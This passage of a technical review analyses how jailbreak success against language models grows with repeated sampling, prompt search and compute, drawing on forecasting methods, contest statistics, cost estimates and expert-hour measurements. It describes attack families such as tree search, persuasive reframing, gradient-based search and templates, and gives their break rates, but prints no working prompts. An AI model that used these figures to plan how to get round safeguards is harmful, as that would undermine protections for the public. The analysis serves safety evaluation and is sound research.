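To test the method, the researchers fitted the line to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the result at 10,000. For text, the predictions missed by 4.4 percentage points on average. They were consistently too low for the models that the attack broke most often.

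### Why unequal difficulty flattens the curve

A power law is surprising because under the basic formula, the chance of N failures on one request, (1 − p)^N, shrinks exponentially, which is much faster than a power law. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the data from the Best-of-N experiments and confirmed that failures on each request did fall exponentially. The power law appeared only in the average over requests.

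The reason is that requests differ in difficulty. Suppose half the requests have p = 1% and the other half have p = 0.01%, so the average p is 0.505%:

| Attempts per request | Broken, easy half | Broken, hard half | Broken, all requests | Prediction from average p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.1% | 4.8% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 63% | 1.0% | 32% | 40% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 9.5% | 55% | 99% |
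| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 82% | over 99.9% |

The prediction from average p is nearly right at 10 attempts but badly wrong at 1,000. Almost all of the average comes from the easy requests, which the attacker has broken by 1,000 attempts. The remaining requests have a success rate one-fiftieth of the average. The attacker needs about 16,000 attempts per request to break 90% of all requests, but the prediction from average p is only 455.

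When requests have only two levels of difficulty, the curve rises, stalls and rises again, but with many levels it climbs slowly and smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the average follows a power law with exponent b if the number of requests at each success rate p varies as p^(b−1) when p is close to zero, and that under mild conditions no other mixture of difficulties produces that power law. This means that, after any number of attempts, there must be some requests hard enough that they have not yet succeeded.

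This explains an exception in the Best-of-N data. Failures on Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model, fell faster than any power law. The attack succeeded on every request to that model within its 10,000 attempts, so there were no very hard requests to slow the fall in the average failure rate.

### Deriving the tail and estimating it with SABER

A convenient way to describe unequal difficulty is the Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Its density is

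f(p) = p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1) / B(α, β),

where α and β are positive numbers that set the shape, and B(α, β) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. The parameter α controls how many requests have a p near zero. When α is below 1, the density rises steeply towards zero, so many requests are very hard.

The expected share of requests still unbroken after N attempts is the average of (1 − p)^N over this distribution. Multiplying f(p) by (1 − p)^N only raises the exponent of (1 − p), so the result is another Beta curve, and its integral is known:

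unbroken share = B(α, β + N) / B(α, β) = [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + N) / Γ(α + β + N)].

The symbol Γ stands for the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. For large N, the ratio Γ(β + N) / Γ(α + β + N) approaches N^(−α), which leaves

unbroken share ≈ C × N^(−α), with C = Γ(α + β) / Γ(β).

A rougher argument gives the same result. After N attempts, an attacker has probably broken the requests with p well above 1/N and probably not those with p well below it, so the unbroken share is roughly the share of requests with p below 1/N. If p follows a Beta distribution, that share is proportional to (1/N)^α. With α = 0.3, ten times as many attempts will halve the number of unbroken requests.

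Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this result into a forecasting method called SABER. The tester makes n attempts on each request and counts the successes. A standard statistical fit then finds the α and β that make those counts most likely. The version that worked best starts from the measured ASR@n and uses only α to extend it:

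1 − ASR@N = (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α.

Suppose 100 attempts break 60% of the requests and the fit gives α = 0.4. The unbroken share is 40% at 100 attempts. At 1,000 it is 40% × 0.1^0.4, or about 16%, so the method predicts ASR@1,000 = 84%.

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 8B with three attack methods and two judges, twelve combinations in all. From 100 attempts per request, SABER predicted ASR@1,000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which puts each request's observed success rate into the basic formula, had an average error of 12.04 points. Most of the difference comes from requests with no successes in the first 100 attempts, because the simpler method sets p = 0 for them and so predicts that they will never succeed.

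These predictions require only a modest amount of data. In one test, ten attempts per request were enough to predict ASR@50 to within a quarter of a point. Using only 40 requests instead of 159 raised the average error from 1.7 to 2.9 points. Developers could also apply a variant of SABER to ordinary usage records, in which some requests have many more attempts than others, but the errors would be larger.

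SABER can also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a chosen success rate. On three combinations, it predicted that breaking 95% of requests would take 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. An attacker needs more attempts when α is smaller. Feng and colleagues say in one passage that a small α means risk grows rapidly, but their formula gives slower growth.

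Two of the three attack methods use models trained to write jailbreaks. That training involved a lot of search, but once it ends, each new prompt is an independent draw from the same attacker. SABER can therefore forecast how much repeated sampling adds after the search is finished. It doesn't work for an attack that adapts to its failures during the test, because the success probability p then rises with further attempts.

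SABER's predictions were too low in nine of the twelve combinations and too high in only two. The straight-line forecasts from the Best-of-N data also tended to be too low. Both methods would underestimate success if the true curve steepens as N grows.

### The dispute over large N

Two groups have argued in 2026 that the curve does steepen, for different reasons. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report that a strong attack can change the power law into something close to an exponential. Their formula is

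unbroken share ≈ C × N^(−ν) × e^(−μN).

The constant ν plays the same role as α, and μ depends on the hardest requests. If some requests are almost perfectly safe, μ is zero and only the power law remains. If even the hardest request has some minimum success rate, μ is approximately that minimum. With a minimum of 0.1%, the extra factor is 0.90 at 100 attempts, 0.37 at 1,000 and 0.00005 at 10,000. A tester who stopped at 100 attempts would hardly notice this factor, even though an attacker who made 10,000 would succeed on nearly every request.

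Halder and colleagues saw this exponential pattern when they added an optimised jailbreak text to requests for Llama 3.2 3B, a small model. Without the added text, failures followed a slow power law. For a stronger OpenAI model, which they call GPT-Turbo-4.5, failures stayed close to a power law even under attack. In their account, the exponential requires an attack strong enough, relative to the model's safety training, to give every request a real chance of success, so a large N alone is not enough.

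*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) offers another explanation for the exponential and disputes the power law. It proposes that the logarithm of p follows a bell curve across requests. This produces fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution does, so the exponent grows slowly with N instead of staying constant. On Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model from Alibaba, the measured exponent rose from 0.13 at 30 attempts to 0.65 at 3,000. Doubling the number of attempts removed about 9% of the unbroken requests at 30 attempts and about 36% at 3,000.

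Biroli compared the forecasts by fitting each law to at most 100 attempts and extending it to 10,000. On two Qwen models and under three ways of judging answers, the drifting law was typically wrong about the unbroken share by a factor of 1.05 to 1.2, the Beta law by 1.25 to 2, and a plain power law by 1.4 to 20. So the Beta law is usable for a tenfold forecast like the one Feng and colleagues tested, but risky for a hundredfold one.

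Biroli attributes the exponential to the size of the test set. Any finite set has a hardest request. Once an attacker has broken all the others, only that request still adds failures to the average, and its failures fall exponentially. The curve then bends even if there are endless harder requests outside the set. When Biroli repeated the analysis on random subsets drawn from 400 requests, the bend came later in larger subsets, as expected under this explanation.

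The choice of judge can also change the shape of the success curve. In Biroli's data, the clearest bend came after about 100 attempts on Qwen2.5 3B, with a small safety model called Granite Guardian as the judge. When Biroli checked a sample of Granite's verdicts by hand, only 2 of the 97 answers that Granite alone had flagged on the 20 hardest requests were harmful. The minimum success rate that caused the bend therefore came mostly from false alarms. Under the stricter HarmBench judge, Qwen's curve did not bend within 10,000 attempts.

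None of this refutes Halder and colleagues. Biroli studied random variants and states that the model does not cover attacks that search for a better prompt, which is where Halder and colleagues found the exponential. A steady rate of false alarms from the judge can't fully explain their result, because it would also have produced a bend without the jailbreak text. However, strange prompts can lead to garbled answers, which a judge might misread more often.

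Running one optimised attack on one model with test sets of, say, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 requests could settle the question. If the bend moves to larger N as the set grows, it comes from the test set. If it stays in the same place, the attack has given every request a minimum success rate. The number of attempts would have to be well above one divided by the lowest p, and people would have to check the flagged answers on the hardest requests. Halder and colleagues could run a version of this test with less work by drawing random subsets from their existing data.

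### Separate budgets for variants and answers

All of the forecasts so far treat attempts as interchangeable. Biroli's model separates the number of prompt variants, N, from the number of answers drawn for each variant, M. It borrows from the physics of glasses, in which particles need random bursts of energy to escape from traps. The probability that one answer is harmful is

p = e^(−(A + V/T)), with a maximum of 1.

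A is a barrier that depends on the request, V is a barrier that depends on the variant, and T is the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. If A = 2 and T = 1, a variant with V = 0 succeeds 14% of the time and one with V = 3 succeeds 0.7% of the time. The attacker can sample another answer with the same A and V, or try a new variant, which changes V but not A.

The chance of at least one success then has two layers:

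ASR@(N, M) = average over requests of {1 − [average over variants of (1 − p)^M]^N}.

In the earlier example, one variant in ten succeeded 1% of the time and the rest never did. An attacker with 1,000 attempts can also mix fresh variants with repetition:

| Variants × answers per variant | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1,000 × 1 | 63% |
| 100 × 10 | 62% |
| 10 × 100 | 48% |
| 1 × 1,000 | 10% |

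An attacker who samples ten answers per variant does almost as well as one who uses a fresh variant for every attempt. Repetition becomes wasteful as M, the number of answers per variant, approaches 100, because by then the attacker has probably succeeded with any variant that can work. Biroli proves that fresh variants are never worse when both kinds of attempt take the same amount of computing. If repeating a prompt takes less computing, because the computer can reuse its work on the prompt, sampling a few answers per variant is more efficient.

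Five numbers describe a model's resistance to a given kind of random change: the average and spread of A across requests, the average and spread of a quantity that sets how large V tends to be for each request, and the correlation between A and that quantity. In the two largest tests, Biroli estimated them from 100 variants of each of 400 requests, with 300 answers per variant, or 12 million answers per model. On one of these models, the five numbers reproduced the measured success rates with an average error of 3.6 percentage points. Fitting two numbers to every request, 800 in all, reduced the error only to 3.4 points. The statistical model also predicted success at four other temperatures from data collected at one.

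A wide spread of barriers makes a model easier to break with few attempts but harder to break completely with many. This is one way safety rankings can reverse as the number of attempts, N, grows. A developer who reports only the average barrier omits the spread, which matters most at large N.

The evidence comes from open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Most tests added random noise to the numbers that represent words inside the model, which a customer of a commercial service can't do. Biroli repeated the test on one model with random changes to the text instead, and a law of the same form fitted the results, with different values for its five constants.

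The Best-of-N data supports the idea that variants differ widely in how often they succeed. When Hughes and colleagues sent a successful variant again, it worked about 20% of the time, far more often than a typical variant. An attacker who notices this and reuses the variant has moved from sampling to search.

### Forecasting for a whole service

A developer needs to know how often harmful answers will appear across all users' requests, as well as how well one attacker will do with a fixed list. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each test request would produce the unwanted behaviour, even when that probability was tiny. They found that the largest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of requests sampled, so they could use a small sample to forecast the worst cases among up to a thousand times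 as many requests.

This method focuses on the opposite end of the distribution from SABER. An attacker who wants answers to every request on a list is limited by the requests with the lowest p, but in a service with millions of users, the first harmful answers come from the requests with the highest p. A test of 1,000 requests might find none with p above 0.01%, while a million requests from the public include one with p = 10%, which needs only a few attempts.

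A developer can use the forecast to estimate the best variant that attackers who sample at random are likely to find. The forecast assumes that the test requests resemble those that people will send later. This assumption is weak for attackers because they choose their requests on purpose.

### Break rates in public contests

The experiments above used small or old models. For current models, the largest public counts come from Gray Swan's contests. The firm's Hazard Hunt ran from 16 to 27 November 2026 and ranked 24 models by breaks per attempt. The rate ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

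Next to this contest, the tracker lists 5.7 million attempts and 157,308 breaks, a rate of 2.8%. These totals probably belong to the Hazard Hunt, although they cover 26 models and the ranking has 24. They can't cover all of Gray Swan's contests, which have included 147 models since September 2024. In an earlier contest on AI agents, held with the UK's AI Security Institute in March and April 2025, Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts and 62,000 breaks across 22 models, a rate of 3.4%.

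The contest rates are also separate from the results of the firm's fixed tests, which produced the earlier figures for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon. On biological weapons requests, each attempt had a 2.9% chance of breaking Astra. For GPT-6.2 Sol, the rates were 2.3% on chemical weapons requests and 3.3% on biological ones.

At a contest rate of 0.3%, the basic formula gives an attacker an even chance of success after 231 attempts, and at 11.4%, after six. These figures assume independent attempts with a fixed p, but contestants read each answer, change their approach and reuse what works. In one contest, Gray Swan also showed them the judges' criteria and gave them feedback on their scores. A contestant's hundredth attempt may therefore have a much higher p than the first, which is the purpose of search effort.

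An attack that works on one target can also work on others. *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk on a month-long agent contest, reported transfer rates of 15% to 50% for working attacks, depending on the model. One good idea can therefore produce many breaks, and counting each break as an independent random success would overstate what random sampling can do.

The totals reported alongside the Hazard Hunt show that the contestants were far from drawing at random. Only 1,179 of 4,508 participants achieved a break, although participants averaged more than 1,200 attempts each. If they had all shared a p of 2.8%, practically everyone who made that many attempts would have succeeded. Either most people gave up after a few messages or skill varied enormously, and probably both are true.

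Other features of the contests lower the rate. Gray Swan counts each user message as an attempt, so a ten-message conversation that ends in one break has a rate of 10%, even if the attack works every time. In the contest with visible scores, a break had to work in every test case, so one lucky answer was not enough. About 7% of submissions met that standard.

A contest rate is therefore best read as the average success rate of messages from a motivated crowd. Gray Swan could separate the effects of sampling and search by publishing how often a prompt succeeded when someone resent it unchanged, and how each participant's success rate changed with practice.

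### Errors that distort the forecast

Even a perfect formula gives bad forecasts if the counts it uses are wrong, and false positives distort the forecasts most. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 0.3% of harmless answers. This has little effect in a test with one attempt per request. But with 100 attempts per request, a model that never gives a harmful answer would appear to give one on 26% of requests, and with 1,000 attempts, on 95%.

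False alarms also cluster on particular requests. In Biroli's tests, Granite wrongly flagged about 1.4% of answers to the 20 hardest requests. At that rate, 100 attempts produce at least one false alarm on 76% of such requests. The hardest requests determine the forecast at large N, so an error rate averaged over the whole test set understates how much false alarms distort it.

A judge that misses harmful answers distorts the forecast less than one that raises false alarms. A judge that misses half the harmful answers halves every measured p, so the true curve reaches each success rate in about half as many attempts as the measured curve. False alarms give every request a minimum measured p, which hides the hard requests that slow the curve's rise.

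Biroli's check of 500 answers from Qwen2.5 3B shows how large both errors can be. Only 14% of Granite's flags were correct, compared with 79% for the HarmBench judge and 88% when both judges agreed. But the HarmBench judge found only 30% of the harmful answers that at least one judge caught. Of the 96 checked answers that neither judge flagged, three (about 3%) were harmful. That sample is small, but the full test had 3.8 million unflagged answers, so even a 1% rate would mean 38,000 missed cases.

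Checking flagged answers by hand removes false alarms but can lead testers to undercount the requests an attack could break. The program in the Best-of-N experiments usually stopped working on a request when the judge flagged an answer. If a person later rejected the flag, the request counted as unbroken, although more attempts might have broken it. Hughes and colleagues think this is why the curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 seemed to level off at large N. A tester can avoid this by resuming the attack after each rejected flag.

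Requests with no successes need similar care, because dropping them leaves only the easier requests and makes a model look weaker than it is. Biroli fitted each request separately and left out those with fewer than three successes, which excluded 20 of the 100 requests for Llama 3.1 8B. The typical p for that model was then about 13%, compared with 6% when the fit included all the requests.

Setting p = 0 for these requests makes the opposite mistake and accounts for much of the 12-point error of the simple method that Feng and colleagues tested. A run of 100 failures shows only that p is probably below 3%. A request with p = 2% would almost certainly succeed within 1,000 attempts, while one with p = 0.001% almost certainly would not. SABER and Biroli's final method both keep such requests and use the rest of the data to estimate how hard they are likely to be.

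The last error comes from changes to the target. Feng and colleagues warn that their fitted α and β describe one set of requests and one combination of attack, model and judge. A developer can change the model, its monitor or its temperature at any time, and each change can alter p. Gray Swan's tracker has reports dated between 10 and 18 November 2026 on three Gemini 4 models, so a forecast for one model can be out of date within days.

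Model updates that change p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, matter most for attackers who sample slowly. Suppose an attacker makes 100 attempts a day for 100 days, and p is 0.1% for the first ten days, until an update cuts it to 0.01%. The attacker's chance of succeeding at least once over the 100 days is about 85%, but a forecast based on the original p would be above 99.9%. If the update instead raises p to 1%, the attacker will probably succeed within a day of it.

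## Measuring what prompt search buys

A program that revises a prompt 25 times also makes 25 attempts, and some of those might have succeeded without any revision. If none of the revisions helps and each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the program still gets at least one harmful answer in about 40% of runs, and its designer may credit the revisions. To measure how much search raises p, the per-attempt success rate, a tester has to separate the effect of better prompts from the effect of extra attempts.

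### Freezing the prompt

A tester can do this by running a search, saving the prompt at several stages, and sending each saved prompt the same number of times. If the later prompts succeed more often than the first one, the search has improved them. In the example above, 50 attempts with either the first or the last prompt would have a 64% chance of at least one success.

The comparison needs to score prompts on newly sampled answers, because search methods tend to keep a prompt that has just worked, and some of those prompts succeeded by luck. In the Best-of-N experiments, a variant that had succeeded once worked again only about 20% of the time, so judging it by its first result would have overstated its success rate fivefold.

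It also helps to compare prompts at more than one number of attempts. Feng and colleagues found that repeated sampling increases success at very different rates for different attack methods, so the most successful method after one attempt may not be the most successful after 100.

Beyer and colleagues ran this frozen-prompt test, with 50 attempts at each step of the search, when they found that only one of five automatic methods consistently improved its prompts. That method was gradient-based, meaning that it uses the model's internal calculations to work out which changes to a prompt would help. The runner-up has a second model rewrite the prompt. For the gradient-based method, the share of 100 harmful requests broken was:

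| Target model | 1 attempt, after 5 steps | 1 attempt, after 250 steps | 50 attempts, after 5 steps | 50 attempts, after 250 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 11% | 20% | 44% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% | 37% | 46% | 79% |
| Llama 3 8B with an added defence | 1% | 2% | 7% | 11% |
| Llama 2 7B with deeper refusal training | 0% | 4% | 4% | 52% |

Without search, 50 attempts per request also broke 46% of the requests to Llama 3.1 8B, so the first five search steps seem to have added nothing. The full 250 steps raised the rate to 79%, while 1,000 attempts per request without search reached only 65%. Whether the search is worthwhile depends on how much more computing a search step takes than a sample.

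A tester who tries each prompt only once can miss an improvement. With a different objective, five steps of the same method succeeded on 64% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B within 50 attempts, compared with 46% for the usual objective. On a single attempt, the two objectives performed almost equally, at 23% and 22%.

The frozen-prompt test measures only the search that happens after the first saved prompt. One of the five methods starts from templates that people wrote, and on two of the models those templates already worked very well at the first step, so the automatic search had little left to improve. The test does not measure the useful search that people had already done by hand.

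A tester can also record why a prompt improves. The gradient-based method raised r, the share of attempts that get past refusal, but hardly changed c, the share of those attempts that are good enough. Beyer and colleagues suspected that this was because the method's objective rewards the model only for starting to comply. But a version that used a judge's harm scores to guide the search gave very similar curves, and they could not explain why.

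Multi-turn attacks raise the same question as automatic revisions, because each turn is another chance for the model to comply. Beyer and colleagues note that Yang and colleagues reached similar findings in *Multi-Turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem* (2025), where much of the apparent effectiveness of these attacks resembled the effect of retrying. A fair test would compare a ten-turn conversation with ten separate attempts at the best single message.

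### Comparing attacks by the computing they use

The frozen-prompt test shows whether a method improves its prompts, but not whether the improvement is worth its cost. For that, researchers put different attacks on one scale, usually the total number of arithmetic operations. Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, compared four families this way: optimisation methods, prompting methods in which a model refines its own attack, sampling followed by selection, and genetic methods that breed new prompts from successful ones. They fitted each attack's results with a saturating exponential, a curve with the general form

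success = S × (1 − e^(−C/k)).

C is the amount of computation used, S is the success rate that the attack approaches as C grows, and k sets how quickly it approaches S. If S = 80% and k = 50 trillion operations, an attacker reaches 51% after 50 trillion operations, 69% after 100 trillion and 79.5% after 250 trillion. An attack with a smaller k is more efficient, and one with a larger S eventually succeeds more often.

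Prompting methods tended to be the most efficient. Wang and colleagues compared prompting and optimisation updates from the same starting point to find out why, and found that the prompting methods made better use of each update. Misinformation was also easier to obtain than other harmful material.

Plain repetition can also produce this curve, so a good fit isn't evidence that an attack is searching. When p is small, the basic formula for a single request, 1 − (1 − p)^N, is nearly equal to 1 − e^(−pN), which is the same curve with a ceiling of 100%. The fitted ceiling may also be too low, because when requests differ in difficulty, success can keep rising slowly long after the fitted curve has gone flat.

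The efficiency result can be reconciled with the frozen-prompt test, in which the gradient-based method improved its prompts most. A gradient-based method may gain more over a long search but less per operation, because each of its steps takes so much computation.

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, give figures for this difference. They attacked small open models with 200 harmful requests, allowing at most ten steps per request, and measured the average computing per request needed to break half of them. In trillions of operations:

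| Target model | Gradient-based search | Rewriting by a second model | Ready-made templates, chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20 | 16 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 174 | 34 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 400 | 39 | 23 |
| Qwen3 4B | not reached | 31 | 21 |

Sampling takes the least effort of the attacks in every row. It picks a template at random for each attempt and ignores the model's earlier answers. Rewriting uses feedback from every answer, but it was not clearly better even when both attacks had ten attempts. Across nine models, rewriting succeeded on a larger share of requests than sampling on three, a smaller share on four and the same share on two. But sampling relies on templates that people wrote, and the count leaves out the search effort that went into them.

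Ten steps is a very short run for a gradient-based search, and Beyer and colleagues ran theirs for 250. The table is therefore a better guide to how the methods perform on small compute budgets than to the best each can do. It also overstates how well large models resist attack. Gradient-based search took 20 times as much compute on the largest Qwen2.5 model as on the smallest, but most of that increase comes from running a bigger model, which has about 14 times as many parameters and needs correspondingly more operations per token.

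None of these amounts would stop an attacker. The gradient-based runs took three to ten hours on one graphics processor for 200 requests, or about one to three minutes each. The need for access to the model's parameters is a more serious obstacle to gradient-based search, because companies keep the parameters of their commercial models private. An attacker can search on an open model instead and hope that the resulting prompt also works on the private one. When Ehghaghi and colleagues tried transferring prompts between two open models, the attack succeeded on 15% of requests.

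### Adaptive attacks on recent Claude models

Results on small open models are poor predictors of how well a guarded commercial service can withstand attacks. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and later Fable 5.1, on 7,826 harmful requests. An uncensored open model wrote the attacks. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models from different companies agreed that the answer was harmful.

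| Type of attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search, which pursues the most promising of several prompts | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Repeated rewriting of one prompt (partial coverage) | 7.7% | 4.7% | not run |
| One persuasive reframing, without feedback | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed disguises, such as encodings and role-play | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

Adaptive attacks, which react to the model's answers, dominate the results for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. On Opus 4.8, tree search broke 8.5% of requests, at least eight times the share that fixed disguises broke, though it also had more tries. The success rates per trial differ by a factor of 50, but this overstates the gap because Franco counts a whole tree search as one trial, however many prompts it sends, and counts each of six disguises for the same request separately. The disguises succeeded 80 times, so together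 they broke at most 80 of the 7,826 requests, or 1.0%.

Most of the tree search's successes also came early. Franco counted 247 of 477 on Fable 5 and 364 of 670 on Fable 5.1 at the first step, before the search had done much refining. Some of the apparent benefit of adaptation may therefore come from sending several versions of a decent opening prompt. Sending only those opening prompts, as many times in total as the full search sends prompts, would show how much the later refinement adds.

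On Fable 5, tree search succeeded twelve times as often as a single persuasive reframing. On Fable 5.1 it succeeded only slightly more often, so an attacker would gain little from searching there. The two results are not fully comparable, because Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1 and let that model score its own prompts during the tree search.

Tree search succeeded less often against Fable 5 than against Opus 4.8, mostly because Fable 5 more often returned no answer. In the two attack families that Franco ran in full on all three models, Fable 5 returned an answer to 56% of attacks and Opus 4.8 to 91%. Among the tree searches that got an answer, the success rates were almost equal, at 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8.

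### The price of a universal jailbreak

Franco counted harmful answers to single requests. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) at FAR.AI estimated the cost of achieving a harder goal, a universal jailbreak that works across a whole domain of requests. They began with 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from published papers, code and online forums. These combine in more than 100 million ways. A program drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester put together another 500 by hand.

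The researchers tried every combination on eight requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. A combination that worked on at least half of a domain's requests went on to 24 more, and one that passed again faced the full set of 72. It counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of that set. The tests took place in July 2026, with these results:

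| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Average cost of finding one at random | $58 | $278 | over $14,000 | over $14,000 |

Timm and colleagues call the random half of this test a random search. In this report, drawing combinations blindly counts as sampling, and it becomes search when the tester keeps the ones that work.

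The expert half gives an unusually clear measure of how much skill helps. On Grok 4.5, 6.3% of random combinations were universal, compared with 77% of the expert's. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rates were 1.8% and 46%. The expert's combinations were therefore about 12 times as likely to be universal on Grok and 26 times as likely on Gemini. The expert had not tailored the set to any of the models, so the gain came from knowing what tends to work, which is itself a product of past searches. But the expert's skill did not uncover new kinds of weakness, since the models and domains that were more vulnerable to the expert's combinations were also more vulnerable to the random ones.

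The prices of $58 and $278 are simple averages: the researchers divided what they spent on a model by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. They also worked out what it would cost an attacker who needs only one and stops on finding it:

cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried.

This attacker tries each candidate on a few requests, drops the weak ones, and makes about 100 attempts with each remaining candidate to check that it is reliable. The estimate also allows for near-duplicates. If ten working jailbreaks are all versions of one trick, an attacker is less likely to find one by chance than if the ten were unrelated.

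The prices depend heavily on the choice of method. For cyber requests to Grok 4.5, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives a simple average of $24 and a more careful estimate of $206. An attacker who skips the quick first check and tests every candidate in full would pay $954. All three figures leave out the cost of building the toolkit. They are useful for ranking models, and the ranking is the same under every method, but they should not be read as what a particular criminal would pay.

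### When a search finds nothing

The figure of $14,000 for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is a different kind of number, because there was no jailbreak to divide by. Timm and colleagues used a statistical shortcut called the rule of three. Suppose a share u of all possible candidates would work. The chance that n random candidates all fail is

(1 − u)^n ≈ e^(−un),

which falls to 5% when un = 3. After 1,000 failures, a tester can therefore be 95% confident that u is below 3 in 1,000. An attacker would then need more than 330 candidates on average, and multiplying by the cost of testing a candidate gives a minimum average cost. The researchers put it at $14,200.

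The lower bound on the cost of an attack is the same $14,200 for all twelve combinations of model and domain in which testing found no successful attack. Two of these are biology on Grok 4.5 and biology on Gemini 3.1 Pro, although both models were cheap to break in other domains. The bound depends more on the size of the test than on the strength of the safeguard. A test ten times as large that still found nothing would have raised it roughly tenfold. Breaking Fable 5 could cost just over $14,200 or a thousand times that.

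It is also a bound on the average effort, so a lucky attacker can succeed with much less. If 0.3% of candidates work, an attacker has a 26% chance of finding one among the first 100, with less than a third of the average effort.

Finding no jailbreaks in a sample doesn't show that none exist. If 0.1% of combinations worked, 1,000 draws would have a 37% chance of missing them all, yet 0.1% of 100 million combinations is 100,000 working jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues also left out every method that adapts to the target's answers, because running such methods on so many candidates would take too many resources. They say these methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models.

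The judge's errors could also hide successes. In a hand-checked sample, FAR.AI's automatic judge missed 24% of the harmful answers. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on 80% of requests would appear to work on about 61% and fail the 75% standard. This probably made little difference for the two strongest models, because people read 200 answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, older models from the same companies, and found no successes.

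The opposite mistake is to count only the searches that succeed. Suppose ten testers each spend up to ten hours on a model. Three break it, after two, three and four hours, and the other seven use all ten hours without success. The average successful search took three hours, but the testers spent 79 hours in total, or about 26 hours per jailbreak. An attacker who can't know in advance which searches will succeed should expect the larger figure. FAR.AI avoids this error by dividing total spending by the number of successes. Ehghaghi and colleagues avoid it by including failed requests in their averages and recording an infinite cost when an attack never reaches half.

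### Hours of expert work

The most expensive part of a serious search is skilled labour, which spending on model access does not include. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025, on requests related to biological misuse. The earlier model took 10 minutes of expert time and the later one took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long. At an assumed wage of $100 an hour, the labour cost rose from about $17 to more than $700.

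The expert took 10 minutes to find and apply a weakness that was already public, whereas the model that took 7 hours required a new jailbreak. Part of the increase therefore comes from a known method no longer working, and only part from new methods being harder to find. Two models are too few to tell how much each contributed, but the comparison does show that the safeguards had stopped an expert from getting in with publicly known weaknesses.

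AISI's experts have found a universal jailbreak in every system they have tested, so for a skilled and patient attacker the question has been how long it takes to find one. The institute expects a novice would take far longer than 7 hours to develop a similar attack.

The hours of effort vary as much between types of request as between models. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of AISI gave figures of 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content, and said open models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Companies have aimed their strongest defences at biological misuse, so a modeller who applies the 7-hour figure to fraud or malware would badly overestimate the effort.

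AISI also reports that its universal jailbreaks extract answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. In the experiments on small models, attackers needed many samples because c, the share of unrefused answers that are good enough, was low and search did not raise it. If a jailbroken leading model answers about as well as an unguarded one, c may already be high for many requests, and an attacker with a good jailbreak would then need few samples.

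### The ability of the attacker

An expert's time is scarce, but a language model can now do much of the searching. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested such attackers in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. They removed the refusal training from 22 open models and used them to attack 29 targets, in more than 600 pairings. Each attacker used methods that imitate human persuasion and had up to 25 attempts per request. An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its score on MMLU-Pro, a general test of knowledge and reasoning.

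For a given target, success depended on the gap between the two models. Panfilov and colleagues describe this with the logit, a function that stretches percentages into an unlimited scale: logit(x) = log(x / (1 − x)). Their curve has the form

logit(success rate) = a + b × gap,

where the gap is the attacker's test score minus the target's, both as logits. The constant a reflects how well the developer has trained the target to refuse, and b shows how much an advantage in ability helps. If b = 2 and an evenly matched attacker succeeds half the time, an attacker one unit weaker succeeds 12% of the time and one a unit stronger succeeds 88% of the time. One unit is roughly the difference between scoring 50% and 73% on the test.

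The researchers conclude that human attackers, whose ability is more or less fixed, will become less effective as models improve. Later evidence makes this doubtful. AISI compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attacks from a public contest and found almost no relation (R² = 0.097, where 1 would be a perfect fit). It attributes strong safeguards mainly to developers' work on them. Franco's results also count against the forecast, because an open attacker model with 32 billion parameters, surely far less capable than Fable 5, still succeeded on 5% of the requests.

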